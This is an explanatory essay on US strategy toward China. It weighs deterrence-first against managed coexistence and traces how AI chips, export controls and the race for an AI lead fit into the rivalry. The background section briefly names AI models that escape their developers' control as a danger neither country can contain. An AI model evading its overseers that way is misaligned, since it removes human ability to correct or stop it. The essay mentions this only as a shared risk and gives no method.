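# Deterrence and Coexistence in US Strategy toward China, and What Each Means for AI Competition

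## Background: the US–China rivalry and how AI became part of it

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two most powerful militaries. They trade heavily with each other, but since 2017 the US government has officially treated China as a competitor. Their most dangerous dispute is over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own and that Washington arms without formally promising to defend. Artificial intelligence has become a second main area of the rivalry, particularly since 2022, when Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

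Most American strategists accept that the rivalry with China is real and will last, but they disagree about what should come first. Some want the United States to deter and outcompete China before negotiating much, while others want the two governments to agree early on terms for coexisting. The choice affects which chips American firms may sell to China, how hard each country races to build stronger AI, and whether the two can agree on any rules to make AI safer.

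### From engagement to "strategic competition"

Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 largely to gain a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The presidents who followed him built on the opening with a policy called engagement. They expanded trade, encouraged American companies to invest in China and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many of them hoped that a richer China with a stake in international institutions would also become more open and less threatening. Every president since Nixon had counted on engagement to transform China before it could upset the global order, according to *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

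Two decades of US policy had assumed that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners. In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), the first Trump administration concluded that this premise had mostly "turned out to be false". It accused China and Russia of trying to erode American security and prosperity, and declared that great power competition had returned. It still wanted to cooperate with competitors, but from a position of strength.

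The phrase "strategic competition" dates from the same month, December 2017, when the White House announced "a new era of strategic competition" in its summary of its new National Security Strategy (reproduced in Erickson 2017, *The Trump Administration's New National Security Strategy*). The Pentagon used the phrase in its 2018 National Defense Strategy, and the Biden administration kept it in its 2022 versions of both strategies. Tracy (2025), in the US Army War College article *Coercive Deterrence*, called this continuity a sign of rare consensus in the US government.

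The second Trump administration has since moved partly away from the language of strategic competition. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* still described a favourable military balance as an essential part of that competition. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* points out that the Pentagon's defence strategy, released in January 2026, stopped calling China a strategic competitor. The Pentagon also moved China down to second place among its regional priorities, behind the US homeland and the Western Hemisphere. Meanwhile, by the White House's figures, Chinese exports to the United States fell from 4 percent of China's economy in 2017 to slightly over 2 percent in 2025, although some Chinese goods now reach American buyers through third countries.

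None of these administrations settled what the competition was for. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Sullivan and Campbell (2019) wrote that Washington had agreed to call the relationship a competition without agreeing on what the two countries were competing over or what it would mean to win. They feared a drift into competition for its own sake and then into confrontation. Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser in 2021, but the administration still called the relationship a competition.

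Others found the same gap. RAND's *It's Time to Drop 'Competition' in the National Defense Strategy* (2021) rejected competition as a goal for the Pentagon because rivalry between states, unlike sports, has no rules, referees or final score, so planners cannot work out from the word what to do or what to leave alone. Neumeyer found that American officials use "strategic competition" to mean both an objective and a situation, and behave differently depending on which they mean. Officials who treat competition as the objective can count any Chinese loss as an American gain, while those who use the term to describe the situation still have to say what the United States wants out of it. Tracy draws a comparison with the last century, when "Cold War" was the name of the situation and "containment" the name of the strategy, which would make "strategic competition" a name only for the situation.

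The argument later turned to whether the United States needs a "theory of victory" toward China at all. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Confucius says*, a CSIS report divided the participants into those who wanted an "end state", a final outcome to work toward, and those who wanted a "steady state", a relationship that the two countries keep within tolerable bounds for as long as it lasts. This division overlaps only partly with the dispute about deterrence and coexistence, since a person can put deterrence first without expecting the rivalry to end in victory.

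### Deterrence, reassurance and the security dilemma

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. Military force is in the background of every kind of deterrence between states, according to the National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997), though governments usually combine it with economic and diplomatic pressure. *Grand Strategy* (2025), published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, distinguishes two main types of deterrence.

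Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. If Taiwan had enough mobile missiles and sea mines to sink an invasion fleet in the strait, for example, Beijing might never send one. Deterrence by punishment means convincing an opponent that, even if an attack succeeded, the harm it would suffer in response would outweigh the gains. If the United States and its allies threatened to cut Chinese banks off from the dollar after an invasion, Beijing might decide that taking the island was not worth the economic damage.

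A threat of punishment works only if the opponent believes the threatener will carry it out, and a government may hesitate to impose sanctions that would also wreck its own economy. Denial depends less on such belief, because the opponent can see the missiles, but it is expensive and the defender has to keep up as the attacker improves. In 2017 the White House favored denial, writing that the United States must convince adversaries it would defeat them and "not just punish them".

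Both differ from compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for threats meant to make an opponent change what it is already doing. In Tracy's account of Schelling, a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline because otherwise the opponent can keep putting off complying. A compellent threat is also harder for an opponent to give in to, because doing so is visible and humiliating.

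Reassurance is a credible signal that one side will not exploit the other's restraint. Deterrence depends on it, because an opponent that expects to suffer whether or not it holds back has no reason to hold back. The National Academies recommended reassurance when a threat of force might provoke the opponent to strike first, and added that it has to go beyond simple declarations. When Washington tells Beijing that it does not support independence for Taiwan, and avoids official acts that would imply otherwise, Beijing has less reason to fear that waiting means losing the island for good.

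The security dilemma explains how two states can end up in danger even if neither wants a war. The scholar John Herz coined the term in 1950 for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. For example, if the United States stations missiles in Japan to defend it, China may see them as preparation for a strike on its mainland and build more missiles, which leaves Japan no safer. The problem is worst when defensive weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones, and when whoever attacks first has the advantage.

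Neither side of the American debate denies any of this. Defense Priorities notes that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each ultimately relies on its own power, and that the old maxim about preparing for war to have peace is accurate but incomplete. People disagree about how much of China's military build-up is a reaction to American moves and how much comes from aims Beijing would pursue anyway. Reassurance can do much to limit the part that is a reaction, but very little to limit the rest.

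### How AI entered the rivalry

AI comes up once in the passages on China that Erickson collected from the 2017 strategy, as a tool the Chinese state uses to rate its citizens' loyalty. In 2025, the White House listed AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power" and called for investment in the energy to run them.

AI lends itself to a contest between states partly because building it takes large amounts of compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up. They have improved frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, through better methods and better data, but also by using far more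 compute. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and the finished model also needs compute each time someone uses it. A country that is short of chips can therefore train fewer strong models and run fewer copies of them.

The supply of these chips is unusually concentrated. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. Chinese firms such as Huawei also design AI chips, but China produces fewer of them and they perform less well. This concentration gave Washington leverage that it lacks for most technologies. In 2022 it began to use that leverage through export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or users, or require a license for it.

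AI also became tied to the dispute over Taiwan, which dominates chip production. The White House gave that dominance as one reason for American attention to the island, but said geography matters more because Taiwan offers access to the wider Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia.

AI also became part of the rivalry because of how it can be used. Armed forces can use it to pick out targets in satellite images, steer drones and plan supplies. Intelligence agencies can use it to search and translate intercepted messages or look for flaws in a rival's software. Companies use it to write code and speed up research, and a country that does this better may grow faster and have more to spend. Much the same chips and models serve all these purposes, so a government that sells them for civilian use cannot easily keep them out of military hands. Governments can also offer AI technology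 to friendly countries. The White House credited President Trump's visits to the Persian Gulf in May 2025 with winning the Gulf states' support for American AI technology, and proposed to enlist European and Asian partners in a similar way.

As of early December 2026, American companies lead in AI. The strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the leading American models.

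AI also poses dangers that neither country can keep outside its borders, such as models that help terrorists make weapons or that escape their developers' control. For that reason, the two governments have held talks about AI while also competing over it.

### Timeline, 2017–2026

- **December 2017.** The first Trump administration published its National Security Strategy.
- **October 2022.** The Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
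- **November 2023.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. They agreed to resume high-level military communication and to hold talks on AI.
- **November 2024.** Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **April 2025.** The United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own to 125 percent and began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons.
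- **May 2025.** Negotiators meeting in Geneva cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days.
- **October 2025.** China widened its rare-earth controls, and President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. On October 30 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and made a truce. The two sides suspended major export controls and additional tariffs in exchange for normal flows of critical minerals, on terms due to expire on November 10, 2026, according to Gupta (2026), in *Xi-Trump September Summit*.
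- **May 2026.** Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the first of the two meetings that CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) covers. They endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and set up a Board of Trade.
- **September 2026.** Xi came to the White House, the first state visit by a Chinese president in eleven years. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
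- **November 19, 2026.** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. Disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

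### The two positions

Deterrence-first is the view that the United States must be superior to China, or at least able to make Chinese aggression fail, before it reaches any understanding with Beijing. Its supporters think American strength also limits what such an understanding is worth, because they expect Beijing to keep an agreement only as long as that strength makes breaking it against China's interests.

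Managed coexistence is the view that the rivalry will last and neither country should expect to win it, so the two should keep it within agreed limits, reassure each other and maintain permanent channels of communication. Its supporters generally want deterrence too, but think deterrence without those limits makes a war that neither side wants more likely.

Most people favor some mixture of deterrence and coexistence, and so do governments. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon called for a strong "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, although the public version did not define the term (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?*). It also proposed wider contacts with the Chinese military and said the American goal "is not to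 dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". According to CSIS, US officials had given Beijing such assurances in private before but had not put them in recent published strategies.

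## The case for putting deterrence first

The case for putting deterrence first has four premises, and the last follows from the others:

1. Beijing's aims conflict with core American interests, and talks will not soften them.
2. Beijing uses periods of calm to build up its strength.
3. American capability restrains Beijing, and American assurances do not.
4. The United States must therefore gain a military and technological advantage first, and an agreement with China is worth only what that advantage can enforce.

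People who accept all four can still want different outcomes. Some want the United States to win the contest with China, as they think it won the Cold War. Others want only to stop China from dominating Asia, and doubt that either country could win for good. Critics often treat these two goals as a single position, although several of their objections apply only to the pursuit of victory.

### Victory or a balance of power

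The best-known call for victory in the competition with China is *No Substitute for Victory* (Gallagher and Pottinger, 2024). Mike Gallagher chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at the time, and Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They accused the Biden administration of giving up a long-term victory for a short-term thaw, and wrote that the competition "must be won, not managed". By winning they meant that China's rulers would stop trying to prevail over the United States in a hot or cold war, and that the Chinese people would look for a way of governing themselves without repression.

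Pottinger and Gallagher said they were not calling for forcible regime change, subversion or war. But they described a China free of communist dictatorship as the only workable outcome, which is why critics say regime change is their goal, even if they don't propose to force it. Their plan would raise US defence spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or 5 percent and put a further $20 billion a year for five years into a "deterrence fund" for Asia. It would also end China's normal trade status and apply the kind of export bans already placed on advanced chips to quantum computing and biotechnology. They expected tensions to rise in the short run and thought Washington should accept that.

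Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, argued in his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial* that the United States has to keep any single power from dominating Asia, and that it can do so by making sure China cannot conquer its neighbours one at a time. Colby became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, and the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* follows similar reasoning. According to the department, a China that dominated the region could effectively veto American access to what will soon be more than half of the world economy, but preventing that "does not require regime change or some other existential struggle".

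Pottinger and Colby debated the aim of US competition with China on June 24, 2024, on a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. According to The Washington Times (2024), Pottinger said that managing competition sounded like the détente of the 1970s and that the United States should try to persuade Beijing it could win neither a hot war nor a cold one. Colby answered that "victory is never final", since the United States had beaten the Soviet Union and now faced Vladimir Putin, whom he considered worse than Mikhail Gorbachev. Pottinger disagreed, because Russia's economy is now a small fraction of America's and Putin relies on Beijing to keep his war going.

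The newspaper also quotes Colby as calling détente with Beijing "dangerous". The captions in C-SPAN's *Former Trump Administration Officials Discuss China Indo-Pacific Strategy* (2024) suggest that he was describing the pursuit of victory as dangerous, and that he would accept détente if the United States entered it from a position of strength. Bonny Lin, a former Pentagon official, agreed with him that Washington should try to change China's behaviour abroad and not its government. But she thought a rough balance was not enough, and wanted Beijing to see that the United States and its allies are clearly stronger.

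Nobody on the panel at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* opposed talking to China. Pottinger wanted frequent direct contact with Xi because, he argued, only Xi can make important decisions. Stephen Wertheim, a critic of American military primacy, was also on the programme but was ill, so the remaining speakers disagreed mostly about what American strength is for.

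### Premise 1: China's aims

Pottinger and Gallagher infer Beijing's aims from what it builds, whom it supports and what Xi says. They wrote that China had more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, was expanding its conventional forces faster than any country had since the Second World War, and was backing Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

*What Does America Want From China?* contains three essays by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues responding to the article, and a reply by Pottinger and Gallagher. Paul Heer, once the US intelligence community's senior analyst for East Asia, disagreed most sharply about China's aims. He accepts that Beijing pursues power ruthlessly, but he thinks it wants a stable world in which to deal with its problems at home. He also thinks it knows that imposing its system on other countries would take too many resources and probably fail.

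Part of this dispute is over whether Xi told Putin in March 2023 that the two of them were driving changes unseen for a hundred years. Heer suspected a mistranslation. Pottinger and Gallagher checked the recording and reported that the original Mandarin supported the usual reading. Xi probably did say it, but a parting comment to an ally is weak evidence of a plan.

Scholars have the same argument over larger bodies of text. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued in *International Security* that China's aims are limited and have changed little, based partly on which terms recur in official Chinese writing. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) responded with a set of letters in *Correspondence*. According to ChinaMed (2026), two of the critics warned that "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence" because Beijing usually attacks the United States in euphemisms rather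 than by name.

The case for deterrence does not depend on the most alarming reading of Xi's ideology. Beijing claims Taiwan and Washington arms it, so their interests conflict whatever Xi thinks about the fate of capitalism. Colby sees more nationalism than Marxism in Xi's talk of national rejuvenation. If he is right, a non-communist Chinese government might want Taiwan just as much, and the rivalry might continue after communist rule ended.

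The claim that talks will not soften Beijing's aims is harder to judge. Talks have changed some of its conduct. After Biden and Xi met in 2023, China restored military contacts and acted against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Neither step addressed Taiwan or China's military build-up.

### Premise 2: Calm and the lesson of détente

Détente was the easing of relations with the Soviet Union that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger began around 1970. They hoped that arms treaties and trade would give Moscow reasons to show restraint. Pottinger and Gallagher consider détente a failure because Washington cut defence spending and muted its criticism of Soviet repression, while Moscow expanded its nuclear arsenal, aided communists in Angola and Vietnam and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. By 1981 President Ronald Reagan was calling détente a "one-way street".

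Pottinger and Gallagher saw the same thing in 2023, when Biden sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August. The United States got military talks, a dialogue on AI and tentative help on fentanyl. China kept supporting Russia, and in the autumn it gave Hamas diplomatic cover. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House and defends that diplomacy, had written that Beijing "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions". Pottinger and Gallagher asked him why the latest concessions should turn out differently.

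Historians and participants dispute almost every part of the analogy. In *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract published in Time, Kissinger blamed Soviet gains on Vietnam, which made Americans reluctant to get involved abroad, and on Watergate, which weakened the presidency. By his account, Moscow would have advanced with or without détente. Heer cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that détente used carrots and sticks to buy time when American power was limited, and that it worked.

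It is also unclear whether pressure won the Cold War. A biographer of Reagan, writing in Inside Story, calls it a myth that Reagan had a plan to bring down the Soviet Union and that his pressure caused its collapse. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan helped to win the Cold War "by focusing on ways to end it". Pottinger and Gallagher answer that the order matters, because Reagan rebuilt American strength before he negotiated and got better results than any of his predecessors.

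That answer depends heavily on Reagan having had Gorbachev, a Soviet leader willing to dismantle much of his own system. Pottinger and Gallagher agree that Xi is nothing like him. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes Xi's complaint that when the Soviet party fell "nobody was a real man" and nobody came out to resist. The 1980s therefore show that strength followed by talks can work with the right partner, but they offer little guidance on how to proceed without one.

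Both sides can also make use of a period of calm. Doshi points out that while Biden's officials were travelling to Beijing, the administration tightened chip controls, began screening American investment in China and sent Taiwan weapons from US stockpiles for the first time. Carlos Salazar, a contributor to *Balancing Acts* (Beckley, Gvosdev and colleagues), argues that an overstretched United States needs calm to rebuild its industry and forces.

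So it matters which side makes better use of the time. Pottinger and Gallagher make a serious argument that diplomacy itself makes Americans complacent. The Biden budget they criticised would have retired 10 ships and 250 aircraft, and cut the production goal for Virginia-class submarines from two a year to one. But they do not show that talks with Beijing caused those cuts, and Congress could have reversed them while the talks continued.

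### Premise 3: Capability and assurance

The war in Ukraine is the main evidence offered for the claim that capability is what restrains an aggressor. Pottinger (2024), in *The Stormy Seas of a Major Test*, notes that Putin attacked Kyiv despite American threats of sanctions, and concludes that deterrence would have been much cheaper than war. In March 2022, Biden also warned Xi that China would face sanctions if it gave Russia material support. According to Pottinger and Gallagher, Xi still sent semiconductors, unarmed drones and gunpowder.

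Both cases are evidence that threats of punishment often fail. They are a good argument for stopping an invasion directly, but they do not show that assurances are useless, since Washington did not rely mainly on assurances in either case.

Pottinger and Gallagher take their more general theory about regimes like China's from Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Reagan. Pipes held that the Soviet government would become less aggressive only when it failed and worried about its ability to govern. Applied to China, this means the Communist Party is dangerous when it is comfortable, so Washington should do nothing to relieve China's economic troubles.

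Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, expect the opposite. They think outside pressure would let Xi rally the country against a foreign enemy and tighten his control. Yet they also credit China's economic troubles with helping to create an opportunity for steadier relations, which Pottinger and Gallagher claimed as support for Pipes's view.

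But a slowing economy can also restrain a government through its need for exports. Josh Freedman, writing in the same symposium as Salazar, thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to risk a crisis over Taiwan because it would endanger those exports. If he is right, trade with the United States helps restrain China, and cutting that trade would weaken the restraint.

Deterrence also depends on reassurance. Takuya Matsuda argues that carelessly changing the wording on Taiwan's status could undo the deterrent effect of weapons. In March 2023 Xi was already accusing the United States of "containment, encirclement, and suppression", words that appear in AEI's *Toward a Western Pacific Defense Concept*.

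Defenders of the premise reply that Washington has tried reassurance. Doshi's research found that the party saw the United States as a threat to its existence even in the years when American policy was largely welcoming. Matsuda adds that "gray zone" pressure, such as coast guard harassment that stays below the level of war, works best against a country that openly fears escalation. This is good evidence that assurances alone do not restrain Beijing, but it does not show that they add nothing to military strength. The Pentagon evidently thinks they add something, since its 2026 strategy combines the build-up with wider contacts with the Chinese military.

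### Premise 4: Advantage before agreements

If the other premises hold, Washington should build its advantage before it bargains. Pottinger and Gallagher would allow intensive diplomacy only from a position of strength "as perceived by both Washington and Beijing". The Department of War likewise presents its military plans as the basis for President Trump to negotiate good terms.

It is hard to know when the United States is strong enough to start talks. A test that depends on Beijing's perception gives Beijing some control over when they can start, and a country that feels behind can always find reasons to wait another year. Doshi raises the related problem that confrontation could bring on a crisis before the United States has built the ships, missiles and factories that were supposed to make confrontation safe.

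The advantage may also be out of reach. *America can't surpass China's power in Asia* (Kavanagh 2024) argues that attempts to preserve American military primacy there are costly and that a larger Chinese role is inevitable. In *Charting the End State for US Strategy Toward China* (Beckley, Fiddler and colleagues), Brendan Flynn notes that China manufactures more than the United States, Japan, Germany and India combined. Pottinger and Gallagher respond that people said similar things about the Soviet Union, whose economy the CIA once put at 57 percent of the size of America's. They put China's at about 65 percent and suspect the true figure is lower. But the Soviet Union never made a large share of the goods Americans buy, and Pottinger and Gallagher concede that the West would find it much harder to disentangle itself from China.

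Allies are a further constraint. Doshi expects them to see a campaign for total victory as irresponsible and to keep their distance. The naval blogger CDR Salamander, in *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, doubts this, arguing that Japan, the Philippines and others under Chinese pressure want a strong backer. Both could be right, since the Philippine government may welcome American missiles and still refuse to join a campaign against communist rule in China.

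The history of arms control supports a weaker version of the premise, that agreements need power behind them but not superiority. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles. Neither had a decisive advantage, but each could answer a violation by building more missiles. The Soviets violated the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, as they admitted in 1989, yet it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The agreement held because both sides had the power to respond.

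### How a denial defence would work

Colby's version requires less than superiority. It starts with the attack he considers most important, an invasion of Taiwan. He thinks a blockade would hurt the island but not make its leaders surrender, so Beijing would eventually have to land troops or give up.

An invasion of Taiwan would depend on sea and air transport. China would have to carry a large army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, then keep it supplied with fuel, food and ammunition. Ships and transport aircraft are easier to hit than troops who have dug in ashore. The defenders therefore need to destroy enough of the transport, early enough, that the troops who do land cannot take and hold the island. This does not require them to control the sea or defeat the Chinese military everywhere.

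Anti-ship missiles, mines, drones and submarines in and around the first island chain, which includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, could cover the approaches to Taiwan. China has spent decades making its own coast dangerous to approach in much the same way, and a denial defence uses the same method against an invasion fleet.

These forces have to survive China's opening missile strikes. To do so, they need hardened shelters, fuel and ammunition stocked in the region before the fighting starts, and many small launch sites instead of a few large bases. Pottinger and Gallagher, who agree with this part of the plan, suggest hiding launchers in commercial shipping containers and fitting ordinary 500-pound bombs with cheap kits that turn them into cruise missiles.

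If all this is in place, Chinese planners should be able to foresee that an invasion would fail. In the Department of War's words, aggression "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting in the first place". If Beijing attacked anyway, it would probably have to strike bases in Japan and the Philippines to have a chance, bringing more countries into the war. Colby's book treats this as a second line of defence, because widening the war would give China's neighbours more reason to resist.

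Some advocates of coexistence also support this kind of military planning. In their 2019 case for coexistence, Sullivan and Campbell wanted Washington to focus on deterring China because the United States would struggle to restore its military primacy.

Deterrence is weakest against an attack that gives the missiles no targets. Lin warned at the 2024 panel that China could at almost any time order its coast guard to stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan, and that the United States had no good response. Pottinger wanted to rehearse that scenario with Japan and Taiwan. Colby thought the scenario deserved analysis but would not decide the outcome. Matsuda observes that gray zone pressure is often a result of successful deterrence, since a government that cannot invade will look for something short of invasion.

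The published strategy also does not mention Taiwan directly, according to CSIS, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that it does not indicate what carrying it out would require. The Stimson Center sees a contradiction between asking allies to do more and promising both a strong defence of the island chain and the ability to strike anywhere in the world, because these promises may lead allies to conclude that their own efforts are optional. The promised global strike capability also worsens the security dilemma, because Beijing can more easily mistake forces with that reach for offensive ones than it can short-range missiles on Philippine islands.

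### What a decisive lead in AI would change

Neither Pottinger and Gallagher nor the Pentagon built this argument around AI. *No Substitute for Victory* treats the 2023 dialogue on AI as a poor result of Biden's diplomacy, since Beijing was already using the technology to spread fake images. When the Pentagon outlines its priorities, it names AI as one of the advances that could help revive arms production. Connor Fiddler, in the same collection as Flynn, goes further and wants the United States to contain China's technology as well as its military, by "actively undermining" its progress.

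Others make a stronger claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended chip controls partly by arguing that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help build better ones. For example, if AI made research ten times faster for a country that was six months ahead, that country would make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in five years.

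If claims like these are right, waiting is more dangerous. A country that falls behind in shipbuilding can build more shipyards, but it might never catch up in a technology that speeds up its own development. A period of calm would therefore be riskier for the leader if the follower used it to close the gap. Agreements would also be less attractive. The leader would give up a chance at lasting advantage by agreeing to slow down, and the follower would have no way to enforce a deal made after the leader had pulled away.

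The two versions of deterrence-first differ on whether the United States should want a decisive lead. Such a lead suits people who want victory. People who want a balance of power need only to make sure that China does not get one. They also have some reason to fear an American lead, because nobody in Beijing would believe that the United States had no wish to dominate while it was trying to become permanently stronger.

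No one knows yet whether an AI lead can last like this. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the best American models, so the United States does not appear to have a runaway lead. But the argument is about systems more capable than today's, so the present gap cannot refute it.

### When deterrence convinces Beijing that time is running out

The $20 billion-a-year deterrence fund would take five years to deliver its missiles and shelters, and Chinese leaders could watch them arrive. An invasion would be much harder by the end of the five years. During the first two, though, it would be almost as easy as before, and Chinese leaders would know that their chances were getting worse.

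Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100, puts the losses from a war at 40 and gives itself a 50 percent chance of success. Attacking is then worth 10 to it (half of 100, less 40). If waiting is worth 20, because the island might come to terms later or the odds might improve, Beijing waits. If the United States then announces its programme and the value of waiting falls to 5, attacking at once becomes the better choice, although the programme was meant to prevent an attack and would do so once complete.

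Washington can give Beijing reason to wait in two ways. The first is to move existing missiles and harden existing bases quickly. If that lowers an attack's chance of success to 40 percent, attacking immediately is worth nothing and Beijing waits. The second is to raise the value of waiting, for instance by credibly assuring Beijing that it will not support Taiwan's independence. If the value of waiting rises back to 15, Beijing waits even though an attack might still succeed.

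Japan faced this choice in 1941. It attacked the United States that December partly because an American oil embargo and a huge naval building programme meant that its prospects would only get worse. In a discussion of historian Eri Hotta's book on the decision, ChinaTalk suggests that better communication in the preceding years might have helped avoid the war. It also mentions Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983 that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to starting a war, but it took place during the confrontational phase of Reagan's presidency that Pottinger and Gallagher admire.

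Supporters of putting deterrence first argue that a tougher policy would not frighten Chinese leaders much more, because those leaders have long believed the United States is trying to hold them down. This is plausible for trade restrictions but less convincing when the declared goal is a China without communist rule, because the party's leaders would then expect to lose power if they waited. As Doshi put it, a Beijing facing a campaign for total victory "would have little reason to exercise restraint".

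Colby's version is stronger because it threatens an invasion fleet but would leave the party in power. He also wants the defence ready early, because nobody outside Xi's circle can know when Xi might act. He argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore prepare as if an invasion could come at almost any time. His plan still has a dangerous period while the defence is being built, but fast deployment would shorten it and limited aims would give Beijing less reason to exploit it.

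An attempt to win a permanent lead in AI would be much harder to make safe. Washington would need time to build such a lead, and Beijing could track much of its progress by watching data centres being built and new models being released. If Chinese leaders believed that the lead would one day let the United States disarm them, they would have a reason to act before it was established, and a promise about Taiwan's status would do little to change their minds.

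## The case for managed coexistence

If Chinese leaders expect to be worse off every year they wait, American military preparations can give them a reason to act early. Supporters of managed coexistence start from that danger. They want the United States to deter China too, but they doubt that deterrence can keep the peace for decades unless the two governments also agree on how they will behave toward each other. Their case runs in four steps:

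1. Neither country can defeat or transform the other at a cost it would accept.
2. Competition without a defined end state feeds itself.
3. Deterrence fails if the other side expects an attack or economic strangulation whatever it does.
4. Competition therefore needs agreed limits, restraint on both sides and working channels of communication.

### What coexistence does not mean

Unlike engagement, coexistence does not depend on China changing. In the best-known statement of the position, Sullivan and Campbell warned that Washington, having failed to transform China through engagement, could repeat the mistake by expecting pressure to make China give in or collapse. They wanted a strategy that would work whatever happened inside China, so they called competition "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved".

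Détente ended when tension with Moscow returned. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a RAND report by Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), describes détente as a halfway measure that its architects never expected to end the Cold War. Coexistence has a similarly modest aim, but it has to work when relations are bad. For example, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea gave the two navies rules for avoiding dangerous encounters. Such rules are most useful when crews regard each other as enemies.

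Graefrath (2026), in *Accommodation*, defines accommodation as making concessions to a rival to avoid conflict with it. Graefrath recommends it for Taiwan, arguing that the island is vital to China but not to the United States and that Beijing's territorial ambitions probably stop there. Coexistence instead requires restraint from both countries, and either can withdraw it if the other cheats. For example, the United States could stop sending cabinet members to Taipei and China could stop flying aircraft close to the island, and either could quickly resume. But if the United States stops protecting Taiwan and China takes it, the United States cannot reverse that. The two ideas still overlap, because Graefrath expects one large concession to remove the main cause of conflict and make coexistence possible.

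Coexistence also differs from joint management of the world by two powers, sometimes called a condominium or a "G2". Sullivan and Campbell rejected that idea, along with any "grand bargain" that left China a sphere of influence in Asia. They thought such a deal would turn American allies into bargaining chips, and that China would probably break the deal once it was strong enough.

The word "coexistence" has caused some of the confusion. Soviet leaders used "peaceful coexistence" for a truce that would last while capitalism decayed, and some scholars use it for a full reconciliation between former rivals. Mazarr and colleagues wanted neither, so they usually call their goal a stable rivalry. That goal is close to what Sullivan and Campbell meant by coexistence.

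### Whether either country could win

Sullivan and Campbell based their doubts about victory mostly on China's size. In the twentieth century, no American adversary, including the Soviet Union, had an economy 60 percent as large as America's. China passed that mark in 2014, and by 2019 it was the largest trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries. To isolate China, the United States would therefore have to ask most countries to give up their largest trading partner.

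Confronting China would also take a greater military effort than it once did. When Washington adopted its present policy on Taiwan in 1979, it could leave open the possibility of defending the island because doing so would have required fairly little military effort, according to Brookings' *A Strategy for Staying Out*. China's military build-up has since shifted the balance across the strait in Beijing's favour.

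Someone who wants to weaken China can accept all these facts. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) describes a strategy of "comprehensive pressure", which would erode China's economic, political and military power even if this made tensions much worse. The strategy does not depend on the Communist Party falling, because a China with a smaller economy and fewer allies would be easier to deter whoever governed it.

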